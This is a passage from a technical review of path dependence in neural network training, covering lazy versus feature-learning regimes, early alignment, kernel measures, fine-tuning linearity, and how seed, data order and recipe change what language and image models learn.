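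Stepwise learning also makes it risky to judge a network partway through training. In *The Accuracy Well*, Gusev, Golikov and Yarotsky (2026) trained image classifiers on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs from small initial weights. Accuracy rose quickly, before the loss had changed much, then dropped sharply and recovered much later. They argue that the early outputs, although tiny, already combine many components of the target in roughly the right proportions. The fastest-growing components then dominate the output, and the network temporarily cannot tell some classes apart. For one artificial task, they proved that accuracy approaches 100%, falls to zero and returns to 100%. The effect depends on depth as well as small initial weights, since a single-layer linear classifier of the digits improved steadily.

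### Early alignment

In two-layer ReLU networks, the hidden units change direction during the early plateau, while the output is still close to zero. *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2025) analyses this phase. With squared loss, the error on each example is then essentially its label, so a unit's input weights turn towards, or directly away from, the label-weighted sum of the inputs on which it is active. They turn much faster than they grow. For an initialization scale λ, the phase lasts for a time of order log(1/λ), and by its end nearly all the active units point in one of a few directions that the data determine. In the cases that theorists have solved completely, there are between one and four such directions.

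The theorem assumes that the function guiding the rotation has no saddle points of its own, which is true for all two-dimensional data but can fail for complicated data sets. When the theorem applies, alignment makes the network simpler, because a thousand units pointing the same way act as a single unit.

Early alignment can also leave training stuck. A ReLU unit gets no gradient from an example on which it is inactive, so if alignment turns too many units away from some part of the data, the remaining ones may be unable to fit it. Boursier and Flammarion constructed a simple data set on which training settles on a solution that doesn't fit the data, even with infinitely many units and unlimited training time. Chizat and Bach's convergence theorem doesn't rule this out, because it relies on units covering all directions, and early alignment with ReLU units can destroy this coverage.

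More width therefore doesn't necessarily undo the effects of early training. It may well make the result more consistent across seeds, because units from any seed turn towards the same few directions. But the data used early in training should have an unusually large influence, because different examples would give different directions.

Related evidence suggests that features learned early can persist to the end of training. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) considers XOR data, where the label depends on whether two binary inputs differ. Under an assumption that the paper supports with experiments, a large two-layer network trained from small initial weights ends up with only the features it learned at the beginning, which are the same as those of a four-unit network.

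### A kernel that earlier data have changed

The diagonal network can show how a brief early stage of training affects what follows. We first train it for a while on the input (1, 0) with label 1, then drop that example and train on (1, 2) with label 2. The table gives the final prediction at (1, 0).

| | No early stage | With the early stage |
|---|---|---|
| Lazy (large a) | 0.40 | 1.20 |
| Feature learning (a = 0.01) | 0.01 | 2.00 |

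In the lazy network, the early example changes only the starting function for later training, which still adds to both coefficients in the usual proportions. In the feature-learning network, the early stage also makes the kernel about 5,000 times larger along the first input than along the second. Later training therefore acts almost entirely through the first input, and the network ends near (2, 0) instead of (0, 1). It no longer fits the early example, whose label was 1.

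This doesn't conflict with the mirror descent result, because training stopped using one of the examples. If it had kept both, the only solution fitting them would have been (1, 0.5), with or without the early stage. The regimes differ in how much a discarded example can change the prediction. Here the early stage moves it by 0.8 in the lazy network and by about 2 in the feature-learning network.

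A commenter under *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* used an interactive web page to train a two-layer ReLU network with 500 units on toy data. Adding an L1 penalty, which grows with the absolute size of the weights, changed the boundary the network drew between the classes. When the commenter applied the penalty for only about 100 steps and then removed it, the network settled on a different boundary from the one it reached without any penalty, and that boundary lasted for at least 5,000 more steps.

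The commenter concluded from this, more generally, that a simple nudge could change the result of training even if almost every random seed led to the same one. An outcome with a probability of one in 10¹⁵ under random initialization takes only about 50 bits of selection to choose, and an early intervention can easily provide that much.

Another commenter replied that such nudges probably work but would not call this path dependence, arguing that "the path basically does not matter" across the runs that the training process really produces. They disagree about which variation to count. The second commenter's definition is the relevant one for a developer who wants to know whether two ordinary runs will give similar results, but someone who hopes to steer a model with an early intervention, or worries that a laboratory might do so by accident, needs the definition that includes nudges.

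The demonstration is weak evidence. The comment reports no repeated runs and doesn't measure how far the boundaries differed. It also doesn't show that feature learning caused the difference. An L1 penalty moves weights in directions that training on the data doesn't affect, so a linearized network would also keep some of the change.

### Different rules from the same data

Tong and Pehlevan (2025), in *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, varied the amount of feature learning in a network and examined which rule it learned. The network had to classify two symbols as the same or different. Each symbol was a random vector, the training pairs used a limited set of symbols, and every test pair used new ones. A network could do well in training by learning about particular symbols, but doing well on the test required a general notion of sameness.

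Four ReLU units are enough to solve the same-different task. Two respond to the sum of the symbols' entries and push the output toward "same", and two respond to the difference and push it toward "different" with a strength of ρ. When the symbols are identical, the difference is zero, so the network always outputs "same". When they differ, the output is correct with probability (2/π) arctan ρ, which is 50% for ρ = 1 and 94% for ρ = 10.

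Networks learned a solution of this kind when feature learning was strong. Tong and Pehlevan set its strength with the same factor γ as Bordelon and Pehlevan, so that γ = 1 corresponded to μP and γ near zero to lazy training. At γ = 1, the input weights for the two symbols became parallel in units that pushed the output toward "same" and opposite in units that pushed it toward "different". These networks generalized after seeing few symbols, regardless of the number of entries per symbol, d. Lazy networks could also learn the task, but they did worse as d grew, and in theory they need up to order d² training symbols. The researchers found the same pattern in tasks with images.

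So a single setting can determine whether a network trained on limited data applies an abstract rule to new cases. This shows dependence on the training recipe, but the study didn't vary the order of the examples. And if the rich networks all learned the abstract rule, they would depend *less* on which symbols they saw in training.

A network can also pass through both regimes in one run. In grokking, a network fits its training data early but starts to generalize only much later. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues argue in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023) that the network first fits the data by something like kernel regression with its initial features, and then slowly learns better ones. They expect grokking when the initial kernel suits the task poorly, training starts out lazy, and the data set is large enough to allow generalization but not so large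 that training and test loss fall together. According to *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena* (2025), experiments by Kumar and colleagues also showed that starting outside the lazy regime, for example by shrinking the initial weights or the output, removes the delay.

On this account, the point at which training stops can matter more than how it began. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) analyses a fast phase that ends near the lazy solution, followed by a slow drift along the set of exact fits towards the feature-learning solution. Weight decay can trigger or speed up the drift. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* lists such transitions among the possible reasons for *low* path dependence, since they can erase what a network learned early. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) notes that many experiments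 link grokking to the size of the weights, but that it remains unclear whether that size causes the delay in generalisation.

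## How close practical training comes to the lazy limit

The networks in which early training shaped the outcome were mostly small, and theorists designed several of them to demonstrate this effect. The lazy results apply to a real network only if its kernel stays nearly fixed during training. Experiments suggest that image classifiers trained from scratch in the usual way are not lazy, while some fine-tuning of pretrained language models is fairly close to lazy.

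### Measuring laziness

The most direct measure compares the kernel before and after training. Take a set of m inputs and let G₀ and G be the m × m matrices of kernel values at the two times. Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, define the kernel distance as

S = 1 − Tr(G₀G) / (‖G₀‖ ‖G‖)

The trace Tr(G₀G) is the sum of the products of the two matrices' matching entries, and the double bars denote the square root of the sum of squared entries. S is therefore one minus the cosine of the angle between the matrices. It is zero if the kernel is unchanged or if every entry has grown by the same factor. Ignoring scale is sensible because multiplying the whole kernel by a constant changes the speed of training but not the function it leads to. The kernel velocity is the distance between kernels a short time apart, divided by that time.

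It's hard to say what counts as a large distance, because a distance well below 1 can still mean a very different kernel. For the diagonal linear network with training input (1, 2), S measured on the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) is 0.0004 at a = 1, where the trained function was almost the lazy one. At a = 0.01, S is only 0.29, even though the kernel grew 5,000-fold along one input, and 0.29 is about as high as S can go in this example.

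A second measure is how closely the linear approximation, given the trained weights, matches the trained network's outputs. A third comes from training the linearized network itself, or fitting its kernel to the data, and comparing its accuracy with the real network's. If the linearized network does much worse under the same training, the real one can't have been lazy, but equal accuracy is weaker evidence that it was.

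### Linearized image classifiers

Chizat and colleagues applied the third measure to two standard convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. They widened each network seven- or eightfold and made it lazy by multiplying its output by 10⁷. Every ReLU unit was active on the same inputs after training as before training, which strongly suggests that the linearization had worked.

| Network | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
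|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, standard | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| VGG-11, linearized | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| ResNet-18, standard | 99.4% | 91.0% |
| ResNet-18, linearized | 55.0% | 56.7% |

In a separate experiment with VGG-11 at its normal width, accuracy fell as the multiplier grew and then levelled off, as expected of a network approaching its linearization.

The gap of about 30 points probably exaggerates how much accuracy lazy training loses, though. The formula for f∞ describes a lazy network that has finished fitting its training data, and the linearized networks had not. Chizat and colleagues attribute this to poor conditioning, meaning that some components of the error shrink extremely slowly. *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* reports 77.4% for a linearized network with a specially designed architecture, and other methods with fixed features reached 82% to 84%. So the experiment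 is good evidence that ordinary classifiers are not lazy, but weaker evidence about how well the best lazy classifier could do.

### When the kernel changes

A network might learn its features early and train almost linearly afterwards. To test this, Fort and colleagues trained a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 normally for a while, linearized it around its current weights, and then trained only the linearized version. Switching after three or four passes through the data, instead of at the start, cut the final error to a third or less. Switching after 30 to 90 of the 200 passes gave about the same error as ordinary training throughout.

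The kernel changed quickly during the first few passes through the data, then at a slow, steady speed. The pattern was the same with a constant learning rate, so it was not just an effect of lowering the rate late in training.

The early phase was also when the order of the data mattered most. Fort and colleagues copied a network at different points in training and trained the copies on differently shuffled batches. Copies made at the beginning ended in separate regions of low loss, with a barrier of higher loss on the straight line between them. Copies made after two or three passes through the data ended in the same region, and their predictions agreed more when the copies were made later. The barrier disappeared at about the time the kernel began changing more slowly. This is a correlation, but one would expect it if batch order matters mainly while training is far from linear.

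Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, disputed that there are two phases. They extracted the kernel at many points in training, fitted each one to the full training set, and plotted its test error against training time on logarithmic axes. The error hardly changed during the first half pass through the data. It then fell along a straight line until the network fitted more than 95% of its training data, which took 32 passes. The straight line means that each doubling of training time reduced the error by the same proportion, so the reduction from pass 1 to pass 2 was proportionally the same as from pass 16 to pass 32. On an ordinary time axis, this looks like a sudden slowdown. Vyas and colleagues accept that their results are compatible with the earlier ones, and the disagreement is mostly about whether "phase transition"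 is a good description.

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Cone Effect in the Learning Dynamics*, looked more closely at the later phase. In their main example, the kernel changed quickly for about 2,000 steps and then kept moving, but its distance from any reference point chosen after those steps rose at first and then stayed nearly constant. They call this the cone effect because the kernel stays within a narrow range of directions. This might also explain the steady velocity that Fort and colleagues saw, since a kernel can keep moving at a constant speed without continuing to move away from a reference point.

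This range is narrow, but it matters for accuracy. Zhou and colleagues also switched networks to linearized training at different points in a 10,000-step run. Later switches generally gave higher test accuracy, even after step 2,000. They present this as a correction to Fort and colleagues, whose second phase of training they interpret as lazy. But Fort and colleagues' networks also needed at least 30 passes through the data before linearizing them became harmless. Fort and colleagues also found that, after the first few passes, a linearized network did as well as a nonlinear one trained at a very low learning rate. The later advantage of ordinary training may therefore depend on using an ordinary learning rate.

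Zhou and colleagues include a counterexample in which the kernel kept changing throughout training and no second phase appeared. So one can't safely assume that the lazy formulas apply after some early point in training.

### More data widens the gap

Accuracy depends on the size of the training set, so Vyas and colleagues also measured how quickly the error falls as the set grows. They trained convolutional networks to tell dogs from horses in realistic synthetic images, using the lazy scaling so that the network and its kernels would behave identically at infinite width. In each case the error fell roughly as n^(−β), where n is the number of training examples.

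| Learner | β | Extra data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Initial kernel of the finite network | 0.185 | 42-fold |
| Infinite-width kernel | 0.213 | 26-fold |
| The network itself | 0.307 | 10-fold |

The last column follows from the exponents, and it shows why a small difference in β matters a lot for large data sets.

Networks a quarter as wide and 16 times as wide had exponents of about 0.28, well above either kernel's. With only 4,000 training images, however, widening the network first helped and then made it worse, moving it towards the infinite-width kernel. The decline was clearer on pictures of house numbers, with 1,000 images and up to 4,096 channels. These networks therefore approached the lazy limit only at widths that were large for the amount of data.

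They also fitted the kernel a network had at the end of training to the same examples the network had trained on. It did almost as well as the network, so the network's advantage seems to come from how its kernel changes. Because kernels went on improving as the training set grew to about a million images, no fixed amount of training produced a kernel that could keep matching the network as the data grew. A kernel frozen after 64,000 images had an exponent of only 0.097 when fitted to varying amounts of data.

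### Transformers

For transformers, some of the best evidence comes from engineers trying to avoid laziness. *Don't be lazy* (Dey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines laziness layer by layer. They update some of the weights that feed into a layer and compare the actual change in the layer with the change its linearization predicts. The layer is lazy with respect to those weights if the relative difference goes to zero as the network grows.

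Depth alone can cause this, as in the locally linearized residual networks mentioned earlier. Suppose a network has L layers, each residual block has two weight matrices, and each block's output is multiplied by 1/√L. Each matrix then has to move by order 1/√L to change the features by a fixed amount overall. Changing one matrix alters the block's scaled output by order 1/L, and the interaction between the two changes is smaller by a factor of 1/√L. At 100 layers the interaction is 10% of the linear effect, and it keeps shrinking as depth increases. If the multiplier is 1/L instead, the matrices have to move by order 1, and the interaction stays as large as the linear effect at any depth. Dey and colleagues call the rule based on 1/L CompleteP, because every layer keeps learning features that are nonlinear in its weights.

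The tests of CompleteP used language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, not counting embeddings. CompleteP needed 11.8% less computation than μP to reach the same loss in a 32-layer model, and 34.4% less in a 179-layer one. The 1/√L rule needed about 20% more than μP at 32 layers.

These savings may not come from feature learning. μP has no depth multiplier, and Dey and colleagues attribute its deficit to learning rates that no longer suit deeper models. The comparison between 1/L and 1/√L comes closer to isolating the effect of laziness, but they offer laziness only as a possible explanation for the difference. Their definition of laziness also concerns only a single update at initialization. The work does show that a rule designed to avoid laziness can also require the least compute for training.

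*Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* (Lauditi, Pehlevan and Bordelon, 2026) examines the trained weights instead. The singular values of a weight matrix measure how strongly it stretches inputs in different directions, and for random initial weights they fill a predictable band. When the researchers trained residual networks on CIFAR-10, the band stayed in place while a few singular values grew beyond it, in much the same way at widths from 256 to 2,048. Training language models, or classifiers on ImageNet, which has many categories, reshaped the whole band. CIFAR-10 is therefore a doubtful guide to how far language models move from their initial weights.

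### Blaming the optimizer

In *Infinite Width Models That Work*, Sernau (2024) argues that infinite-width kernels do badly at least partly because they imitate plain gradient descent, while practitioners use better optimizers such as Adam. Sernau doesn't think missing features are the main reason, because an infinitely wide random layer already contains every feature that its units could have learned. Sernau proves that the final layer can reproduce any change to the features just by giving more weight to the useful ones.

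Adam rescales each weight separately, which breaks the kernel description, so Sernau's variant averages the rescaling over all the units in a layer. Its updates are then combinations of training gradients, as in plain gradient descent, and only the coefficients differ.

Sernau tested this in a six-layer transformer trained on web text for 40,000 steps, replacing its fully connected blocks with one of four versions. A kernel imitating plain gradient descent did worse than an ordinary block whose first layer was frozen. Neither can learn features within the block, so feature learning there can't explain the difference. A kernel imitating Adam closely matched the frozen block at many widths.

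The frozen block differs from the ordinary one, however. Sernau expects the Adam-like kernel to match a fully trained block at infinite width, but leaves the test to future work. The theoretical argument is also incomplete. It establishes that the final layer can represent what feature learning would have produced, and that training stops improving the loss at the same points. It doesn't establish that both methods lead to the same function, because many functions can fit the same data. If a model of this kind fits its data exactly under squared loss, the Adam-like updates lead to the same function as plain gradient descent, because only one combination of the training gradients fits the data. A better optimizer would therefore reach that function faster but wouldn't change how the model generalizes.

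Experiments by Vyas and colleagues also suggest that the optimizer is not the full explanation. They trained the network and its kernels with the same optimizer, and the network's exponent stayed between 0.26 and 0.33 when they changed the learning rate, removed momentum or used the full data set at every step. Sernau's result is still a reason for caution, because training a kernel with a weak optimizer can make lazy training look worse than it is.

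### Strong features and good features

Göring, London and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, object to the assumption that a network whose kernel changes more has learned better features. They separately measure the strength of feature learning, by how much the kernel changes, and its quality, by how much lower the network's test error is than its initial kernel's.

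For a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the strength was about the same with the true labels as with randomly shuffled ones, which contain no general pattern to learn. On artificial "staircase" functions, whose terms build on one another, the kernel moved more for true labels than for shuffled ones once there were enough examples. But multiplying the network's output by 100 removed this difference and left the test error largely unchanged.

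The quality of the features varied with the task. On the staircase functions, networks beat their kernels by orders of magnitude beyond about 1,000 examples. On CIFAR-10, the two improved at similar rates up to about 10,000 examples. These results suggest that a lazy model can be a reasonable guide to accuracy when data are scarce. They don't contradict Vyas and colleagues, who used other networks and much larger data sets.

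Göring and colleagues are right that kernel movement is a poor predictor of generalization. For path dependence, however, how much the kernel moves matters more than how well the network generalizes. A network that memorizes shuffled labels has useless features, but its kernel has still moved, so the argument that training order doesn't matter no longer applies to it.

### Fine-tuning from a pretrained network

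Fine-tuning often uses few examples and changes the model little, which makes a linear approximation more plausible. The relevant kernel is then the pretrained network's kernel. In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022), Malladi, Wettig and colleagues computed this kernel for RoBERTa-base, a language model very small by current standards, and tested it on 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per class.

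Malladi and colleagues turned each task into a fill-in-the-blank problem like those used in pretraining. To classify a film review, for instance, the model compares "great" and "terrible" as the missing word in "It was ___". They proved that if wider pretrained models get ever closer to solving such a task before any fine-tuning, then fine-tuning becomes lazy as width grows. Roughly speaking, the model has little error left to correct, so its weights move very little.

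Kernel regression consistently came within 10% of the fine-tuned model's performance on 12 of the 14 tasks. On one set of film reviews, with 64 examples per class, it scored 89.2% and fine-tuning scored 89.7%. On eight of the 12 tasks, fine-tuning also passed two direct tests of laziness: the linear approximation around the pretrained weights had to recover at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and the kernel's entries had to change by less than a set amount. Malladi and colleagues chose both thresholds by hand, and half is lenient, so fine-tuning on these eight tasks could fairly be described as roughly linear.

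Fine-tuning seems to leave the lazy regime when the task looks unlike pretraining or the steps are large. For sorting questions by type, the prompt was just a colon, and the kernel scored 77.8% against 93.2% for fine-tuning. Without prompts, some gaps grew from 3 points to as much as 16. On a news-sorting task, the kernel did well but fine-tuning with Adam was not lazy, apparently because the best learning rate was large. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2025) showed in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* that penalizing the distance from the pretrained weights can directly encourage laziness.

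Even if fine-tuning is perfectly lazy, the final model still depends on pretraining. The formula for f∞ still applies, but f₀ is now the pretrained function, and the influences wᵢ come from the pretrained network's kernel.

Suppose pretraining has left the coin agent with a kernel nine times as strong along "coin" as along "end". Fine-tuning on ordinary levels, where the two coincide, must raise the score of the rewarded spot. A lone coin then gets 90% of the rise and a lone end gets 10%. If pretraining had left the opposite kernel, the same fine-tuning data would raise the score of a lone end more than that of a lone coin. In both cases, the order of the fine-tuning examples makes no difference if training continues until all of them fit. But the order of training before fine-tuning may have determined which kernel the agent had.

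*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2025) applies similar mathematics to larger language models to study how a training step on one example changes the model's predictions on another. For a small step, the change in log-probabilities is approximately the product of the error on the training example, the kernel between the two examples, and a matrix that converts changes in the model's raw scores into changes in log-probabilities. For example, a step on a handwritten 4 also makes the label "4" more likely for a similar-looking 9.

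Ren and Sutherland's analysis requires only that each individual step be nearly linear. It uses the kernel at the current step, and that kernel may be different a thousand steps later. The analysis is sometimes taken as evidence that fine-tuning as a whole is nearly linear, or lazy, but it is weaker evidence than that of Malladi and colleagues, who compared the kernel before and after fine-tuning.

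### Reinforcement learning

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the step-by-step approach to Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that samples several responses and reinforces those that score better than the rest of their group. The model generates new training responses at every iteration, and the effective learning rate varies from token to token.

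Training a model on its own samples can bring path dependence back even if the kernel never changes. Suppose a model chooses between two responses, with one adjustable score for each, and both responses receive the full reward. A simple method samples a response and then makes it more likely. With a learning rate of 0.5, one draw of the first response raises its probability from 50% to 62%, so it is more likely to be sampled again. After enough steps, one response is much more likely than the other in nearly every run, and which one depends on chance. The scores are the weights here, so the kernel is exactly constant, but the usual argument that the order of training data doesn't matter fails because the runs no longer train on the same data.

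GRPO would not update on this tie, because neither response scores higher than the other. But the responses it trains on still depend on what the model has already learned, so a fixed kernel alone would not show that its outcome is independent of the path.

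## How much practical networks vary with seed and recipe

The feature-learning limits predict that sufficiently wide networks learn nearly the same function from every random seed. Experiments support this fairly well for inputs that resemble the training data. But unfamiliar inputs sometimes show that runs with almost identical scores follow different rules.

### Agreement across widths

Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) carried out the first large test in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*. They trained networks of increasing width under μP and compared their losses, outputs on individual test inputs and internal representations. Nobody can train an infinitely wide network, so they used the widest network in each series to approximate the limit.

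| Data | Width at which networks nearly agreed | Training |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5M (five million small images) | 128 | One pass |
| ImageNet | 512 | Four passes, with heavy random alteration of the images |
| Wikitext-103 (Wikipedia text) | About 4,000 | One pass |

These are ordinary widths. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has a width of 12,288.

Besides reaching similar losses, wide networks gave the correct answer similar scores on individual images and words. In transformers, the attention matrices, which record how much each word draws on the others, became nearly identical as width grew. The networks had clearly learned features. In the image networks, for example, the inputs to the units no longer followed a bell curve after training, and their new distribution was much the same at every width. Vyas and colleagues did not find this consistency under the lazy scaling.

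On ImageNet and Wikitext-103, the agreement between narrow and wide networks broke down later in training. Narrow networks matched wide ones at first and then did worse, and wider networks continued to agree for longer. The width needed to approximate the limit therefore grows with the length of training. Language models now train on far more text than Wikitext-103 contains, so a width of 4,000 may be much too small for them. Vyas and colleagues also acknowledge that their experiments provide little evidence about what happens when width and training time increase together, as they do when a laboratory scales up a model.

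Late in training, the gap in loss between a network and the infinite-width limit fell as a power of the width, with a different exponent for each task. The theory of small corrections to the mean-field limit predicts an exponent of 1 for every task, so it doesn't describe this stage well, though a limit still seems to exist.

### Narrow networks share their errors

A finite network differs from the infinite-width one for two reasons. The first is noise from the random seed. Its variance fell in inverse proportion to width, as theory predicts, and averaging the outputs of many runs removes it. The second is an error shared by all narrow networks, which Vyas and colleagues call the bias of narrower width. In narrow networks this bias was much larger than the noise, and a single wide network did better than the average of many narrow ones.

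Suppose a narrow network's loss is 0.10 above that of its infinite-width limit, with 0.02 due to noise and 0.08 due to bias. Averaging ten runs lowers the excess to 0.082, and averaging more runs can't bring it below 0.08. Comparing seeds reveals only the noise, so close agreement between them is poor evidence that a network is near its infinite-width limit.

The bias in narrow networks seems to come from slower learning. Width hardly changed the eigenvalues of the kernel in a lazy toy model or of the final kernels in the CIFAR-5M networks. But in narrow networks, more of the target function lay in the components that are slow to learn. This fits the earlier finding that narrow convolutional networks learned more slowly even after averaging over seeds.

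Networks agreed less readily when they were trained with repeated passes over a smaller data set. With 200,000 images, test performance converged as the networks widened, but performance on the training images did not. When half the labels were wrong, the differences between seeds were much larger, and some averages of narrower networks beat averages of wider ones.

### Language models from different seeds

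Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, tracked how much models trained with different seeds disagreed over the course of training. They used Pythia, a family of small open language models built for research, in five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. For each size, they compared five seeds by measuring the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the models' probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word). The divergence is zero only if the probabilities are identical.

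| Training steps | Disagreement between seeds | What the models are learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Steady | Very little; all tokens are about equally likely |
| 16 to 256 | Falls sharply | How common each token is |
| 256 to 2,000 | Rises sharply | To use the context |
| After 2,000 | Falls slowly | To make better use of long contexts |

The models' loss fell throughout training, even while their predictions were becoming less alike. Models can become more accurate while agreeing less. Suppose the true probability of some next word is 90%, and two untrained models both give it 50%, so they agree but are both far off. If one later gives it 97% and the other 80%, both are closer to the truth, but they no longer agree.

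Larger models reconverged faster in the last stage, while the smallest hardly reconverged at all and finished about as far apart as they had started. Common words and function words such as "the" became fairly stable across seeds, but nouns, verbs and adjectives stayed more variable. For rare tokens, the models differed more at the end of training than before it began. Fehlauer and colleagues tested only 4,662 tokens, and they warn that the gradual increase of the learning rate at the start of training may have affected the early stages. Still, the larger models' slow reconvergence is roughly what one would hope to see if they were approaching a common limit.

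*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine new seeds to the original Pythia run at each model size. Accuracy on standard tests was generally consistent across seeds, except in two of the ten runs at the largest size, where the loss had spiked during training. Seeds agreed less on individual answers. On two sets of science questions, Cohen's κ between seeds settled at about 0.5, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. With four equally popular answers, this means two seeds would give the same answer to about 62% of the questions.

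Each model's agreement with its own final answers kept rising until the end of training, but its agreement with models trained from other seeds had stopped changing by about step 10,000, so the runs were settling on different answers. Some of this disagreement presumably comes from questions on which a small model is close to guessing.

Even the loss can depend on the seed. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes eight language-model runs with the same, apparently ordinary recipe. Five reached a perplexity (the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better) between 19.0 and 19.7. The other three ended at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5. Each batch contained only 16 sequences, compared with 1,024 for Pythia, which may have made these runs less stable.

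### Initial weights and data order

The Pythia seeds change both the initial weights and the data, because the software shuffles documents before packing them into training sequences. The results therefore can't show how much each contributes to the differences between runs.

Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, separated the effects of initial weights and data order. They trained models with a billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens, then trained a classifier to recognize which of three models had written a passage. When both the initial weights and the data order differed, the classifier was right 46% of the time, against 33% for guessing. When only the initial weights differed, it was right 40% of the time. Data order had the greater effect on how often the models used particular words. Initial weights seem to affect word frequencies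 too, since a classifier using only those frequencies scored 38% on models that differed only in their initial weights. Suzuki and colleagues' suggestion that initialization has no effect on word frequencies therefore seems too strong.

These differences are subtle. The models had nearly identical benchmark scores, and the classifier had up to a million passages per model to learn from. By comparison, the same method identified models from six different developers, trained on different data, 85% of the time. Still, *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports that transformers favour certain tokens before training, that the favoured tokens depend on the seed, and that the preference stays detectable throughout training.

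Early training can also have a lasting effect even when different seeds give similar results, as the infinite-width theory allows. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested the effect of first training three-billion-parameter language models on artificial strings of brackets. Without this stage, average scores ranged from 54.0 to 54.5 across three seeds. The bracket stage raised the score by 1.7 to 1.9 points in every seed, more than three times that range. It also gave the models extra data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of order. Seeds mattered more on a grammar test, where scores without the bracket stage varied by 1.6 points and the stage helped with some seeds and hurt with others.

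### How training forgets the initial scale

Das and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on the effect of the recipe. Their classifiers were nine-layer residual networks trained on CIFAR-10. With plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) at a low learning rate, test accuracy varied by 26.5 points across initialization scales after 300 passes through the data, and still by about 26 points after 5,000.

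With Adam, the spread was only 4.3 points. Adam used no weight decay here, so the optimizer itself was responsible for the smaller spread. The tuned SGD recipe that removed the spread also used momentum and randomly altered the images.

Das and colleagues explain these results by a forgetting time, which depends on the recipe and not simply on the number of passes. In their smallest example the network's output is abx, with two weights a and b. As in the diagonal network, gradient flow conserves a quantity, here the imbalance a² − b², and finite steps erode it. A step of finite size η changes a by −ηgb and b by −ηga, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the product ab. Working out the new imbalance gives

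a² − b² → (1 − η²g²)(a² − b²)

Each step therefore removes a small fraction of the imbalance, proportional to η². Small batches speed this up because they make g noisier. Weight decay of strength λ shrinks the imbalance much more directly, multiplying it by e^(−2λη) at each step. Adam rescales the two gradients separately, so their effects on the imbalance no longer cancel, and the imbalance can change at a rate proportional to η instead of η².

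Adding up these effects over all the steps in a run gives three measures of how much a network should have forgotten:

- **Plain SGD:** the sum of η²/b, where b is now the batch size.
- **Weight decay:** the sum of λη.
- **Adaptive optimizers such as Adam:** the sum of η.

The table applies the first measure to plain SGD, ignoring the gradual reduction of the learning rate during each run.

| Learning rate | Batch size | Passes | Sum of η²/b | Spread in test accuracy |
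|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 128 | 300 | 0.0007 | 26.5 points |
| 0.001 | 128 | 5,000 | 0.012 | About 26 |
| 0.01 | 128 | 300 | 0.07 | 23.8 |
| 0.01 | 16 | 300 | 4.7 | 9.7 |
| 0.1 | 128 | 300 | 7.3 | 8.1 |
| 0.1 | 16 | 300 | 470 | 4.5 |

The order is right, and it explains why 5,000 passes achieved so little. Raising the learning rate tenfold has as much effect as training a hundred times longer.

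Weight decay shows a sharper threshold. At a learning rate of 0.01 and a batch size of 128, the spread was 17.4 points when λη summed to 0.94 and less than one point when it summed to 4.7. In the two-weight example, these sums would leave 15% and less than 0.01% of the original imbalance. But a value of 4.7 on the SGD measure left a spread of 9.7 points, so the measures aren't directly comparable. Das and colleagues present them as an organizing principle for the experiments, not as a theorem about real networks.

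The initialization scale may also have acted partly as a learning rate. These networks use batch normalization, which rescales activations to a standard size. When it follows a layer, multiplying that layer's weights by c leaves the network's output unchanged but makes their gradient c times smaller. Each step is then c² times smaller relative to the weights. The largest initialization scale was 25 times the smallest, so at the start of training, relative steps in such a layer were 625 times smaller at the largest scale. Smaller steps could therefore explain some of what looks like a memory of the initial weights.

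A spread of zero across scales leaves open whether networks trained from different seeds learn different functions. The experiment varied the scale of the initial weights, not the seed, and each accuracy is an average over ten seeds, which largely cancels out the differences between individual runs. The result of training can depend on the seed even when it doesn't depend on the scale. In the three-layer coin agent with small initial weights, for example, halving all the weights leaves the winning feature unchanged, but a new seed may give the other feature the head start.

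*Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (Kataria, 2026) compared the effects of seed and recipe on grokking by training small networks on arithmetic with 384 combinations of settings. Nearly all the networks with strong weight decay generalized within 150,000 steps, but fewer than 60% of those with the weakest did. Doubling the training data made the networks generalize about four times sooner. Changing the seed typically shifted the timing by only 8%. The shift was as large as 18% in a weakly regularized network that generalized so close to the end of training that chance could decide whether it did so in time.

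### Equal scores, different rules

Most of these comparisons used test data similar to the training data, which can miss large differences between runs. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test sentences. But accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence does not imply the second.

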